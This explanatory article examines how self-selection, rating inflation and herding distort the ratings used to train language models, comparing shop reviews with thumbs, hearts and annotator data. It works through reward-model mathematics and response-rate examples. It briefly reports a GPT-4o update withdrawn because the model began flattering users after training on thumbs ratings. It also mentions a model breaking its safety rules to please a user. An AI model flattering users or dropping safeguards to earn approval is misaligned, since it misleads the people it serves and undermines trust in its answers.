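# Self-selection, rating inflation and herding in the human ratings used to train language models

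## How ratings are collected from shoppers and from users of language models

Online shops publish customers' ratings of products, and later customers use those ratings to decide what to buy. Companies that develop language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also collect ratings. People mark an answer as good or bad, or say which of two answers they prefer, and the companies use these judgments to train the model further.

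Research on consumer reviews has found three recurring distortions in judgments of this kind. Self-selection means that the people who choose to rate differ from those who don't. Rating inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality. Herding means that later ratings move toward the earlier ones that raters can see. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the video game store Steam, points out that most customers never write a review, which leaves much room for self-selection. Whether language models inherit these distortions depends on whom a developer asks, what the developer asks about, and how training uses the replies.

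### How a reward model works

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three stages. The developer collects human judgments of the model's answers, fits a reward model to those judgments, and trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a second model, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt (the text a user types) and an answer and returns a single number. It is used in place of human judges, who could not read the millions of answers that training can produce.

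Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The mathematics comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula gives each answer a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, turns this into

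P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. For each pair in the training data, the developer computes the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, which makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible under the model.

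The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that any shift that depends only on the prompt also leaves the fit unchanged. Pairs therefore show which answer people prefer and how reliably they prefer it, but not whether either answer was good, since the chosen answer may be wrong and only less so than the other.

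Single ratings need a different loss. The reward model is a classifier that outputs a probability p that the answer earns a "yes", and the loss is −log p when the person said yes and −log(1 − p) when the person said no. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier at Meta on the heart-shaped "love" reactions in the company's chatbot. Users send a heart to about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% so that the classifier had enough to learn from, and labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. They used the classifier alongside a Bradley-Terry model that they had fitted to annotators' comparisons.

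Zeros in such data are ambiguous, because a user who sent no heart may have disliked the answer, or may have liked it and moved on. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models signals such as copying, liking and sharing as the product of two quantities that are each 0 or 1. The first is whether the user liked the answer, and the second is whether the user acts on such feelings. A copy appears in the log only when both are 1, and the other three combinations all appear as 0.

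The last stage uses the finished reward model to change the language model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company presents a prompt, lets the model write responses, rates them with its reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Formally, training maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers, whatever that reward measures, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Han and colleagues had the model write four candidate answers to each prompt and trained it towards the one with the highest score. A developer can also combine several reward models. In the three versions that Han and colleagues compared, the helpfulness score had a weight of 0.7, the safety score 0.3, and the love score 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

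### Four sources of judgments

Paid annotators supply much of the data. The developer or its contractor sends them prompts and answers to judge, along with long written instructions. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, under which data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. Annotators often record their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a plain win or loss before training. Some developers instead ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each answer, though comparisons are more commonly used for training. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI selected annotators for its 2022 pipeline partly for their agreement with the researchers' judgments, and about half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

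ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users of Meta's chatbot can press on a message and attach a heart. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. The survey deliberately sought out people who give feedback, so its figures indicate which features those people use, not how many users give feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of its GPT-4o model partly on a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings, but withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

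A product can also show two answers side by side and ask the user to pick one. OpenAI collects such choices when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users. Lambert notes that some applications use these choices for training and others only to compare models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where anyone can compare two answers in this way and pick one or call a tie. Each visitor types a prompt and gets new answers to it, so there are no earlier votes on those answers for the visitor to see.

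Upvotes on public forums resemble shop reviews more closely than the other ratings used to train language models do. On sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, readers vote for answers that other people wrote, and the site shows a running total and often puts the most popular answers at the top. A developer can turn the totals into training pairs by treating the higher-voted of two answers to the same question as the chosen answer.

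### Four steps in any rating

Shoppers and chatbot users come to give ratings in much the same way. A person gets a product or an answer, decides whether to rate it, and picks a score. They may have seen other people's scores before any of these steps. In *Online Product Opinions*, Moe and Schweidel (2012) model the decision to post a rating separately from the choice of which rating to give, and find that earlier ratings affect both. In a shop, earlier ratings also influence who buys.

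Different distortions arise when shoppers decide what to buy and when they decide whether to rate it. People mostly buy what they expect to like, so a product's buyers tend to view it more favorably than the public would. This is called acquisition bias. Buyers with moderate opinions then rate less often than buyers with strong ones, which is called underreporting bias. Following an earlier analysis by Hu and colleagues, *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) uses these two biases to explain the J-shaped distribution of product reviews, which has many top scores, some bottom scores and few in between.

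Chatbot users choose the chatbot and write the prompt, but unlike shoppers, who choose the product they rate, they don't choose the answer in advance. Only people who use ChatGPT can rate it through its interface. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and are also the most inclined to like such answers. A reward model fitted to their ratings could wrongly predict that users in general like jargon. Randomly assigning prompts to annotators removes the correlation between what people ask and what they like, although annotators' tastes still differ.

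The table sets out how far each source is open to distortion at each step, with shop reviews for comparison.

| Source | Getting the item | Deciding to rate | Picking a score | Seeing other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop reviews | Exposed: buyers choose the product | Exposed: most stay silent | Exposed: scores can crowd the top | Exposed |
| Paid annotators | Mostly protected: the developer assigns items, but also hires the people | Mostly protected: rating is the job | Exposed on 1–5 scales, less so in comparisons | Normally protected |
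| Thumbs and reactions | Exposed: users choose the product and write the prompt | Exposed: most stay silent | Exposed: one or two buttons, no middle | Normally protected |
| Side-by-side choices | Exposed: users write the prompt | Partly exposed: users can ignore the request | Less exposed: no absolute score to inflate | Normally protected |
| Upvotes on public sites | Exposed: readers choose the page | Exposed: most only read | Exposed: up or down | Exposed: the total is on display |

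A platform can change one step without changing the others. On 30 October 2019, Steam began asking players whether they would like to review a game they had recently played. Daily reviews roughly quadrupled, from about 17,000 to 70,000, according to figures from Steam's owner that Chen and colleagues cite. The request reached people who already had the game, so it affected the decision to rate but not acquisition bias.

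### What silence does to the average

We can state the effect of that decision exactly with some notation. Let Y be 1 if a person was satisfied with a product or an answer and 0 if not. Let R be 1 if the person left a rating and 0 if not. Let q be the share of satisfied people among everyone who got the item. Satisfied people rate with probability a = P(R = 1 | Y = 1), and dissatisfied people with probability b = P(R = 1 | Y = 0). Both are averages of the response propensity, the chance that someone who has seen the item leaves a rating. Suppose for now that all ratings are honest.

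The share of all people who are satisfied and also rate is then q × a. The share who are dissatisfied and also rate is (1 − q) × b. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of satisfaction among raters:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1) / P(Y = 0 | R = 1) = [q / (1 − q)] × [a / b].

The odds of satisfaction among raters equal the odds among all users multiplied by the ratio of the satisfied users' response rate to the dissatisfied users' response rate. If 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, the true odds are 4 to 1. If 2% of the satisfied users and 8% of the dissatisfied users rate the model, the developer receives 16 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down, so the satisfaction rate appears to be 50% instead of 80%. Doubling both response rates would produce 64 ratings with the same even split. More feedback reduces the random error in the estimate, but it doesn't reduce the bias unless the ratio of the response rates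 also changes.

A developer also cannot work out that ratio from the ratings. An even split between positive and negative ratings could come from a model that satisfies 80% of its users, if dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond, or from a model that satisfies half its users, if both groups are equally likely to respond. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes that dissatisfied users of a language model are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The paper presents this range as the working knowledge of people who run such systems and does not measure it. By the identity, a model that satisfies 80% of its users would receive 73% positive ratings at the low end of the range and 40% at the high end.

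Statisticians classify missing data by its cause. Ratings are missing completely at random when the chance of rating does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a equals b and the average is sound. They are missing at random when the chance depends only on information the analyst has. For instance, programmers might rate more often than poets, while satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group rate equally often. The analyst can then calculate satisfaction within each group and weight the groups by their true size. Ratings are missing not at random when the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself. Then a and b differ even among people with the same recorded information, and weighting the groups no longer removes the error.

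Early evidence that real ratings belong in the last category came from online radio. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed 5,400 listeners of a Yahoo music service in 2006, and 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The team then asked each listener to rate ten songs picked at random. Four- and five-star scores were far rarer for these songs than for those the listeners had chosen to rate. The survey answers are direct evidence about the decision to rate, though they are self-reported. The gap in scores is harder to attribute to that decision alone, because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked and so mostly heard songs they already favoured.

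A biased average may still rank products correctly. If a/b is the same for every product, each product's odds of a positive review are multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Chen and colleagues prove this for a prompt that multiplies the odds of a positive review. With a/b at one quarter, products that satisfy 60%, 80% and 90% of buyers would show 27%, 50% and 69% positive reviews. Han and colleagues in effect applied a common factor on purpose when they raised the share of loved answers from 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of answer.

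Chen and colleagues treat the common factor as a benchmark, since products differ in who responds and what those people think. For example, a terse style of answer might satisfy 90% of users, but its unhappy readers might be eight times as likely to respond as its happy ones. A chatty style might satisfy 80%, with unhappy readers only twice as likely to respond. Among raters, the terse style would score 53% and the chatty one 67%, so a reward model fitted to those thumbs would favour the chatty one. With a signal that records only approval, such as a heart, the share of answers that earn one is q × a, so any difference in how readily satisfied people respond directly affects the comparison. Evidence of such differences comes from Han and colleagues, who observed that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often send one to end a conversation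 warmly.

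## Who writes product reviews

Acquisition bias arises when shoppers decide what to buy, and underreporting bias arises when buyers decide whether to write a review. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2014), in *Can online word-of-mouth communication reveal true product quality?*, describe how these two decisions affect each other. A shopper reads the existing reviews, forms an expectation of the product's quality, and adjusts it for features that anyone can check before buying, such as the author of a book. The shopper buys if the product seems worth the price. After using it, the buyer compares the experience with the expectation and decides whether to write a review. The next shopper reads any new review along with the earlier ones.

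People who hate horror novels rarely buy them, so they rarely review them. Some buyers misjudge what they will like and leave low ratings, so the size of this acquisition bias differs between products. *Alone, Together*, which tests a model of ratings on data from the book site Goodreads, predicts that ratings favour weaker and more divisive products, because only people with a strong taste for such a product will buy it despite its faults. A novel that would divide the general public can therefore have uniformly good reviews.

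Most researchers attribute underreporting bias to the satisfaction of sharing a strong opinion, whether to brag or to complain. Reviewing a mediocre product takes as much effort but is less satisfying. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020), a study of hotel guests, finds that people are more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings, though less so if they are used to posting.

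Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, propose a second mechanism. People with moderate experiences may simply stop being potential reviewers sooner, because they forget or because other tasks take over. In the paper's model, a buyer posts a review in each period with probability r, and a buyer who hasn't posted drops out for good with probability d. The share of buyers who ever post is then

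r / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − d)].

Suppose every buyer has a 5% chance of posting on any given day. If 5% of the buyers with extreme experiences drop out each day, 51% of them eventually post. If 30% of the buyers with moderate experiences drop out each day, only 15% of them do. Buyers with extreme experiences are more likely to post in this example because they have more days in which to do it.

### A worked example

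The table shows the honest ratings, from one to five stars, that 1,000 hypothetical people would give a product if they all used and rated it. It also shows the reviews that would appear if people with strong opinions responded more often.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions of all 1,000 people | 100 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 1,000 | 3.30 |
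| Response rate | 12% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 10% | | |
| Reviews if everyone buys | 12 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 54 | 3.37 |
| Opinions of buyers if half the people at 1 and 2 stars never buy | 50 | 75 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 875 | 3.54 |
| Reviews from those buyers | 6 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 3.78 |

Three stars is the most common opinion but is tied for the least common rating in reviews. People with one- or five-star opinions make up 30% of all people but write 59% of the reviews. This underreporting of moderate opinions changes the shape of the distribution but raises the mean only from 3.30 to 3.37, because the extra negative and positive reviews nearly cancel out. Acquisition, or who buys the product, has a larger effect on the mean, which rises to 3.78 when half of the people who would give one or two stars never buy.

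This rule holds only while critics and fans respond at similar rates. Suppose instead that all 1,000 people buy the product, but those who would give it one or two stars respond half as often, at 6% and 2% respectively. The shop would receive the same 45 reviews. Nobody could tell from the reviews alone whether the missing critics had never bought the product or had bought it and not reviewed it, although a shop that knows who bought the product can use the fact that some buyers left no review as evidence.

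The two biases also reinforce each other. The missing critics raise the mean rating by 0.24 stars among all buyers, but by 0.41 among reviewers. Low ratings make up a third of reviews but only a quarter of buyers' opinions, so halving them raises the mean more among reviewers.

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, derive the general condition under which an average is sound. In their model, opinions follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, centred on the product's true quality m. People whose opinion would fall below a buying threshold never buy. Buyers whose opinion lies between a lower and an upper cutoff stay silent, and everyone else posts an honest review. With many reviews, the average approaches m + s × k, where

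k = [φ(b) − φ(l) + φ(h)] / [Φ(l) − Φ(b) + 1 − Φ(h)].

b, l and h are the buying threshold and the two cutoffs, measured in standard deviations from m. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. If everyone buys, φ(b) and Φ(b) are zero, and the average is correct as long as the two cutoffs are equally far from m. For example, suppose buyers don't write a review when their opinion is within one standard deviation of m. If the 7% of people whose opinion would be more than 1.5 standard deviations below m don't buy, the average review is 0.52 standard deviations too high. If every buyer wrote a review, it would be only 0.14 too high.

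### One CD rated by everyone

To see what ratings look like without either bias, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a randomly chosen music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them to listen to it and rate it on a website that closely resembled Amazon's. Sixty did so. Their ratings had a single central peak and a mean of 3.12, with 3% of the students giving five stars and 7% giving one star. On Amazon, the same CD had a J-shaped distribution and a mean of 3.54, with nearly half of the ratings at five stars and 17% at one star. The difference between the means was statistically significant at the 5% level.

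The students also said how strongly they felt about their ratings and how willing they would be to post them on Amazon. The two answers correlated at 0.62, which is consistent with underreporting bias, though people may not do what they say they would.

The experiment removed both biases at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the higher mean on Amazon. It covered only one CD, and the students may have had different tastes from Amazon's customers. A student who hears an album for a study may also form a milder opinion than a fan who has played it for weeks. Even so, the two sets of ratings were distributed very differently. About 90% of the students gave two, three or four stars, compared with fewer than 40% of the reviewers on Amazon.

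The paper also examined 4.25 million Amazon ratings of nearly 80,000 books, DVDs and videos, collected in 2005. The average was about four stars in each category. The researchers ran two tests on every product with at least 20 ratings. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far the ratings depart from a bell curve, rejected the bell curve for virtually every product. The dip test, which measures how far the ratings depart from the closest distribution with a single peak, rejected a single peak for 90.17% of products.

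These figures overstate the case for a J shape. Ratings on a scale of five whole numbers can never form an exact bell curve, so the first test will reject any product that has enough ratings. The dip test is meant for continuous measurements, and many identical scores can trigger a rejection by themselves. It rejected a single peak even for 58% of the books that averaged around five stars, which have little room for a second peak. Simpler counts are more convincing. More than 90% of products in each category had more five-star than one-star ratings, and even the products that averaged about three stars had peaks at both ends of the scale. An average of three stars on Amazon usually meant that buyers disagreed, not that they found the product mediocre.

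### How the shape varies between platforms

*The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) examined 64 earlier papers drawn from published surveys of research on online reviews and found that 30 used Amazon's reviews. The researchers therefore assembled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They measured polarity, which on a five-star scale is the share of ratings at one or five stars. If people chose their stars at random, polarity would be 40%. More than two-thirds of the platforms exceeded that level, including Amazon, Airbnb and Google's restaurant reviews. Netflix, the beer site RateBeer and the film site MovieLens averaged below 30%. Almost all the platforms had more positive than negative ratings.

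The best single predictor of polarity was how many reviews the typical reviewer had written, which accounted for 39% of the variation between platforms. The researchers reason that people who have written only one or two reviews probably chose their most striking experiences, while prolific reviewers cover most of what they try. To check this, they surveyed 95 users of the review site Yelp about how often they ate out. The number of reviews a person wrote per month explained 74% of the variation in the share of restaurant visits they reviewed.

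Platforms differ in many other ways. For instance, RateBeer and MovieLens use longer scales than Amazon, so a very good product need not get the top score. Comparing reviewers within one platform avoids this problem. On Yelp, infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars in 57% of their ratings, compared with 36% for frequent reviewers of the same restaurants. Frequent reviewers might still be more moderate people, or might have learned to use the whole scale.

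Schoenmueller and colleagues addressed that possibility by randomly assigning 149 students to review either the last restaurant they had visited or one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Another 158 students did the same with books. Reviews of the last restaurant or book peaked at four stars, while reviews that students chose to write clustered at the ends of the scale. Students in both conditions had picked the restaurants and books themselves, so acquisition bias can't explain the difference. This experiment therefore isolates underreporting better than the CD experiment does. The single peak at four stars instead of three also suggests how acquisition bias alone affects ratings.

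The 2018 working paper *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* calls selective reviewing "the main driver" of the extreme distribution, while the later published article calls it "an important driver". The platform comparison supports the weaker claim, because most of the variation between platforms remains unexplained.

Selective reviewing also makes averages less useful. For 39 popular songs, Schoenmueller and colleagues compared Amazon's average ratings with those from a survey in which 146 people rated every song they knew from an assigned list. The survey averages explained 17% of the variation in the songs' sales ranks on Amazon, while Amazon's averages explained 0.4%. When nearly all reviewers are enthusiasts, most songs get similar scores, so the number of reviews is a better indicator of a song's popularity than its average rating.

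### Early buyers and later buyers

Acquisition bias can change during a product's life, because the keenest customers buy first. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, model a reader's view of a book as a combination of attraction to what the reader can see before buying, such as the author's name, and the quality the reader discovers afterwards. If the two have correlation ρ, a reader whose attraction is z standard deviations above average will rate the quality, on average, ρ × s × z higher than the public would, where s is the standard deviation of quality ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, readers who are one standard deviation keener than average would rate the book 0.4 stars higher, on average, than the public would.

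If fans tend to like a book more than other readers do, the model predicts that its ratings will fall as less devoted readers arrive. If early buyers are harder to please, as may happen with some business software, ratings will rise. If how early people buy is unrelated to how much they like the product, ratings should stay flat.

Li and Hitt tested this on about 135,000 Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardback books. The average of all reviews posted up to week t after release followed the curve

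3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156t).

The average book started 0.42 stars above its long-run level, and the excess halved about every four and a half weeks. Average ratings fell significantly for 70.8% of books and rose for 18.2%. Running averages drift slowly even when the underlying ratings are random, so some of these trends may be due to chance. But chance would produce about as many rises as falls, and falls were nearly four times as common.

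Ratings were more likely to decline for authors who had already published many hardbacks and so probably had more fans waiting. This pattern is harder to explain as a general tendency for ratings to drop. But later reviewers may also react to the ratings they see, which could create a trend even if the same kinds of people kept buying.

Early ratings can mislead later buyers too. Among the books with falling ratings, 27% dipped below their long-run average before recovering. The dip typically lasted from the sixth to the nineteenth week and averaged 0.16 stars. Li and Hitt attribute it to shoppers who trusted the fans' ratings, bought a book that didn't suit them, and then reviewed it harshly. If shoppers had corrected for the early reviewers' tastes, ratings would have declined smoothly to the long-run level. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) conclude that shoppers recognise both self-selection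 biases and consider features of the ratings other than the average, but correct for them only partly.

Whether acquisition bias counts as an error depends on whose opinion the average should represent. Schoenmueller and colleagues point out that a person who already plans to buy may want to know only what other buyers think. In the worked example, that person's benchmark would be 3.54 stars instead of 3.30. But good ratings also attract people who wouldn't otherwise have bought, as the early buyers in the book data show, so this defence has limits.

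### Rival explanations

A J-shaped distribution could also reflect real disagreement, with many people loving a product, some hating it and few in between. If so, the two peaks should remain when everyone gives a rating. They disappeared for the CD and for the students' most recent books and restaurants, which counts against real disagreement as a general explanation. Disagreement may still explain the ratings of particular products, such as a strongly partisan book.

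Asking more customers for reviews makes the reviews less extreme, which suggests that unprompted reviews overrepresent extreme experiences. Brandes and colleagues found 10% fewer extreme reviews after a travel site sent customers a reminder, and *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) also found that requests made ratings less extreme. Most of the extreme reviews remained after the 10% reduction, perhaps partly because some customers' experiences really were extreme and partly because other customers ignored the email.

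Experiences can also change over time. Wu, Fang and Sun, in *Shifting Standards or Changing Preferences?*, used language models to compare the text of nearly seven million Yelp reviews with their star ratings. They attribute 80% of the growth in one-star ratings to worse experiences and 65% of the growth in five-star ratings to looser standards. These figures explain why extreme ratings have become more common, but they don't measure how many customers with moderate opinions stayed silent in any year.

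Acquisition bias cannot produce a J shape by itself because, as Brandes and colleagues note, it explains the many very positive reviews but not the many very negative ones. People might also exaggerate, turning a mild complaint into one star and mild approval into five. Hu and colleagues argue against this explanation because exaggeration would stretch both ends of the scale equally, and because their students, who used a similar website, rarely gave extreme scores. The second argument is weaker than it looks, since the students were rating for a study and had no public audience to impress or seller to punish.

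Ratings can also be polarized without reviewers imitating earlier ones. Schoenmueller and colleagues looked only at the first review of each of 2.3 million books on Amazon and about 80,000 restaurants on Yelp. These reviewers had no ratings to copy, but their scores still clustered at one and five stars.

Fake reviews are harder to rule out, because they can produce the same patterns as both biases. According to *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), sellers more often post fake praise for themselves than fake criticism of competitors. Fake praise raises the average, as acquisition bias does, and may also cluster in the first weeks after release. To check for this, Li and Hitt removed the first five reviews of every book, which friends of the author or publisher would be most likely to have written, and the downward trend was almost unchanged.

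In the comparison of 25 platforms, those that verify their reviewers did not have less polarity, and in the raw figures they had, if anything, more. This also suggests that fakes did not cause most of the polarity. Sterner warns that strict checks can worsen self-selection by leaving fewer people able or willing to post, which can make the remaining reviewers even less representative.

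## Who rates the answers of language models

Shop ratings are usually too high, because people mostly buy what they expect to like. Ratings of language models don't consistently lean either way. People who rate Anthropic's assistant Claude press thumbs-up about four times as often as thumbs-down, while a system described by researchers at Cisco received almost twice as much negative feedback as positive. Part of the difference may come from the quality of the answers. The rest comes from who gives ratings, which answers they rate, and who is still using the product when ratings are collected.

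### How often users respond

Meta's figure of 0.1% of messages with a heart counts only approval. Thumbs, which also record disapproval, are rare too. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google provides to its own programmers. They sampled 372 people who had each sent it more than ten requests during nine weeks of spring 2025. These programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left at least one rating in 2% of their conversations, even though they were regular users and colleagues of the tool's developers. The researchers attributed the low rate to the programmers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

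The fullest public record comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta later released many of the conversations along with their ratings. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and that 19% of conversations contained one. About 4% of messages received a rating. BlenderBot was far weaker than today's models and people visited it largely out of curiosity, so these rates are a poor guide to those of a modern assistant.

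All three BlenderBot figures describe the same ratings, so a response rate means little until one knows whether it counts messages, conversations or people. The bot wrote about 12 messages per conversation. If every message had the same 4% chance of being rated, 39% of conversations would contain a rating, twice the actual share. Ratings are therefore concentrated in the conversations of people who rate often, and a million ratings represent the opinions of far fewer than a million people. The pattern is milder for Google's assistant, where 2% of conversations contain a rating and an even spread would produce about 3%.

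### Which way the ratings lean

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. If dissatisfied users respond 1.5 to 6 times as often as satisfied ones, as Morandi and Viswanathan assume, the true share of satisfied users is between 86% and 96%. If satisfied users respond more often, it is below 80%.

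The Cisco figures suggest the opposite. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system with 34% positive raw feedback but an estimated true quality of 83%. The odds of a positive rating were 0.52 to 1, while the estimated odds of satisfaction were 4.9 to 1. By the odds identity, dissatisfied users must have been about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. This ratio is well above the paper's own range of 1.5 to 6, which would put true quality between 44% and 76% for the same raw feedback.

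The 83% is a statistical model's estimate from an earlier filing, which Gupta and Morandi made in 2025 to put their method on public record. Morandi and Viswanathan later tested the core of that method on simulated feedback with a known answer, and its estimate was 26 percentage points too low. They left testing it on a real deployment, with independently labelled answers, to future work. The gap between 34% and 83% is therefore good evidence that raw feedback can look very bad, but weaker evidence of how good the system was.

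A ratio of 9.5 could arise even if unhappy users were no more likely to respond than happy users who asked for the same thing. The filing also reports response rates that differ by more than 28 to 1 between types of interaction. Suppose that 80% of requests are routine and satisfy 97.5% of users, while the other 20% are difficult and satisfy 25%. Suppose also that people rate the difficult requests 28 times as often, with happy and unhappy users equally likely to respond within each type. In this invented example, true satisfaction is 83% and the feedback is 34% positive, which matches both published figures. In the terms used earlier, the ratings are missing at random once the analyst knows the type of request, which makes the error much easier to remove.

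BlenderBot's rated and unrated messages can be compared directly, because Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of both. Three people read each message, and the majority decided whether it was good. The table combines the four reasons that users could give for a thumbs-down.

| User's rating | Messages | Judged good by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
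| Thumbs-down | 55,798 | 48.8% |

Weighting the judgments by these counts gives an estimate that about 82% of all messages were good. Users rated 3.3% of the good messages and 6.8% of the bad ones, so a bad message was 2.1 times as likely to get a rating. Because of this selection, the share of good messages was lower among those that users rated, at 68%.

But only 48% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The remaining drop, from 68% to 48%, comes from disagreement about what a good message is. Users gave a thumbs-down to about 27,000 messages that the crowdworkers considered good, and a thumbs-up to about 5,000 that the crowdworkers considered bad. Applying the odds identity to the two totals alone, 82% and 48%, would make bad messages seem 4.9 times as likely to be rated as good ones, more than double the true ratio. The identity assumes that raters judge by the same standard as whoever determines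 the true quality. If Cisco's users were stricter than the standard behind the 83%, the figure of 9.5 is too high for the same reason.

Pranksters account for little of this disagreement. The researchers classed about a quarter of BlenderBot's conversations as adversarial because they contained enough flagged messages. But even in ordinary conversations, crowdworkers approved of 54% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. An outsider reading a conversation can only guess what the user wanted to find out, and the crowdworkers may have been too easily pleased.

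### What decides the direction

People choose a chatbot once and then bring it hundreds of different requests, so even users who like it overall get bad answers, and they can rate each one. Acquisition bias therefore affects who uses the chatbot but does little to prevent them from getting bad answers. As a result, the choice of whether to leave a rating affects the average more than it does for products in a shop.

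That decision depends on what the feedback achieves. Nam and colleagues also used a language model to classify the feelings that programmers expressed in their next message to the assistant. About 7% of all turns expressed a negative reaction and 1% a positive one. The researchers suggest that programmers often need to complain to get a better answer, whereas praise changes nothing. Human readers agreed with the model's label in 85% of the cases it called negative and 69% of those it called positive, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the imbalance. Heart reactions in Meta's chatbot, by contrast, are skewed towards positive feedback by design.

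People write bad reviews partly to get a problem fixed or to warn other customers. A thumbs-down does neither, because it doesn't repair the answer and other customers never see it, but it is a quick way to vent or to help the developer. Some companies have also offered rewards for criticism, which recruits people who are looking for faults. Cooper and Zafiroglu recall that OpenAI ran a contest in late 2022 for reports of ChatGPT's risks and harms, with prizes of $500 in credits.

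A product's purpose probably affects its ratings as well. Programmers and office workers mostly want a task done and can see when it has failed, while a person who wants company or advice may have no such test. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages by what the user wanted and reports, in a passage quoted by National Review, that "Asking" messages consistently get better direct feedback than others. A product that people use mainly for questions would then have better ratings than one they use mainly for tasks, even if both ran the same model.

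Positive feedback isn't always a sign of a good exchange. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that when users expressed approval in their own words, the prompts behind it were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In one example, a user was pleased that the model had broken its safety rules.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Acquisition bias acts on chatbots mainly over time. People who dislike the answers stop using the product, and the developer then hears only from those who stayed. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in their second week. Each ten-point rise in the share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds of staying, and the same rise in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds. The analysis accounted for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't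 show that bad answers caused people to leave.

Nam and colleagues found a similar link among Google's programmers. People whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15. Many programmers have little choice of tools at work, so a consumer product might lose its critics faster.

Departure enters the odds identity as one more factor. If satisfied users stay with probability s and dissatisfied users with probability t, then the odds of satisfaction among raters are

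[q / (1 − q)] × [s / t] × [a / b].

In the earlier example, 1,000 users gave 16 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, although 800 of them were satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied users leave, those who remain will give about 14 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down in the next round. The positive share will rise from 50% to 60% even though no answer has improved.

A rise in the share of positive ratings doesn't by itself show that a model has improved. Claude's share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, which nearly doubled the odds of a positive rating. Anthropic released better models during those months, and they may account for the whole rise. But the share would have risen as much if about half of the dissatisfied users had left, and a change in what people rate could also have raised it. Sharma and colleagues found that software development, the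 largest category, made up a shrinking share of the rated interactions, while health, relationships and other personal subjects grew.

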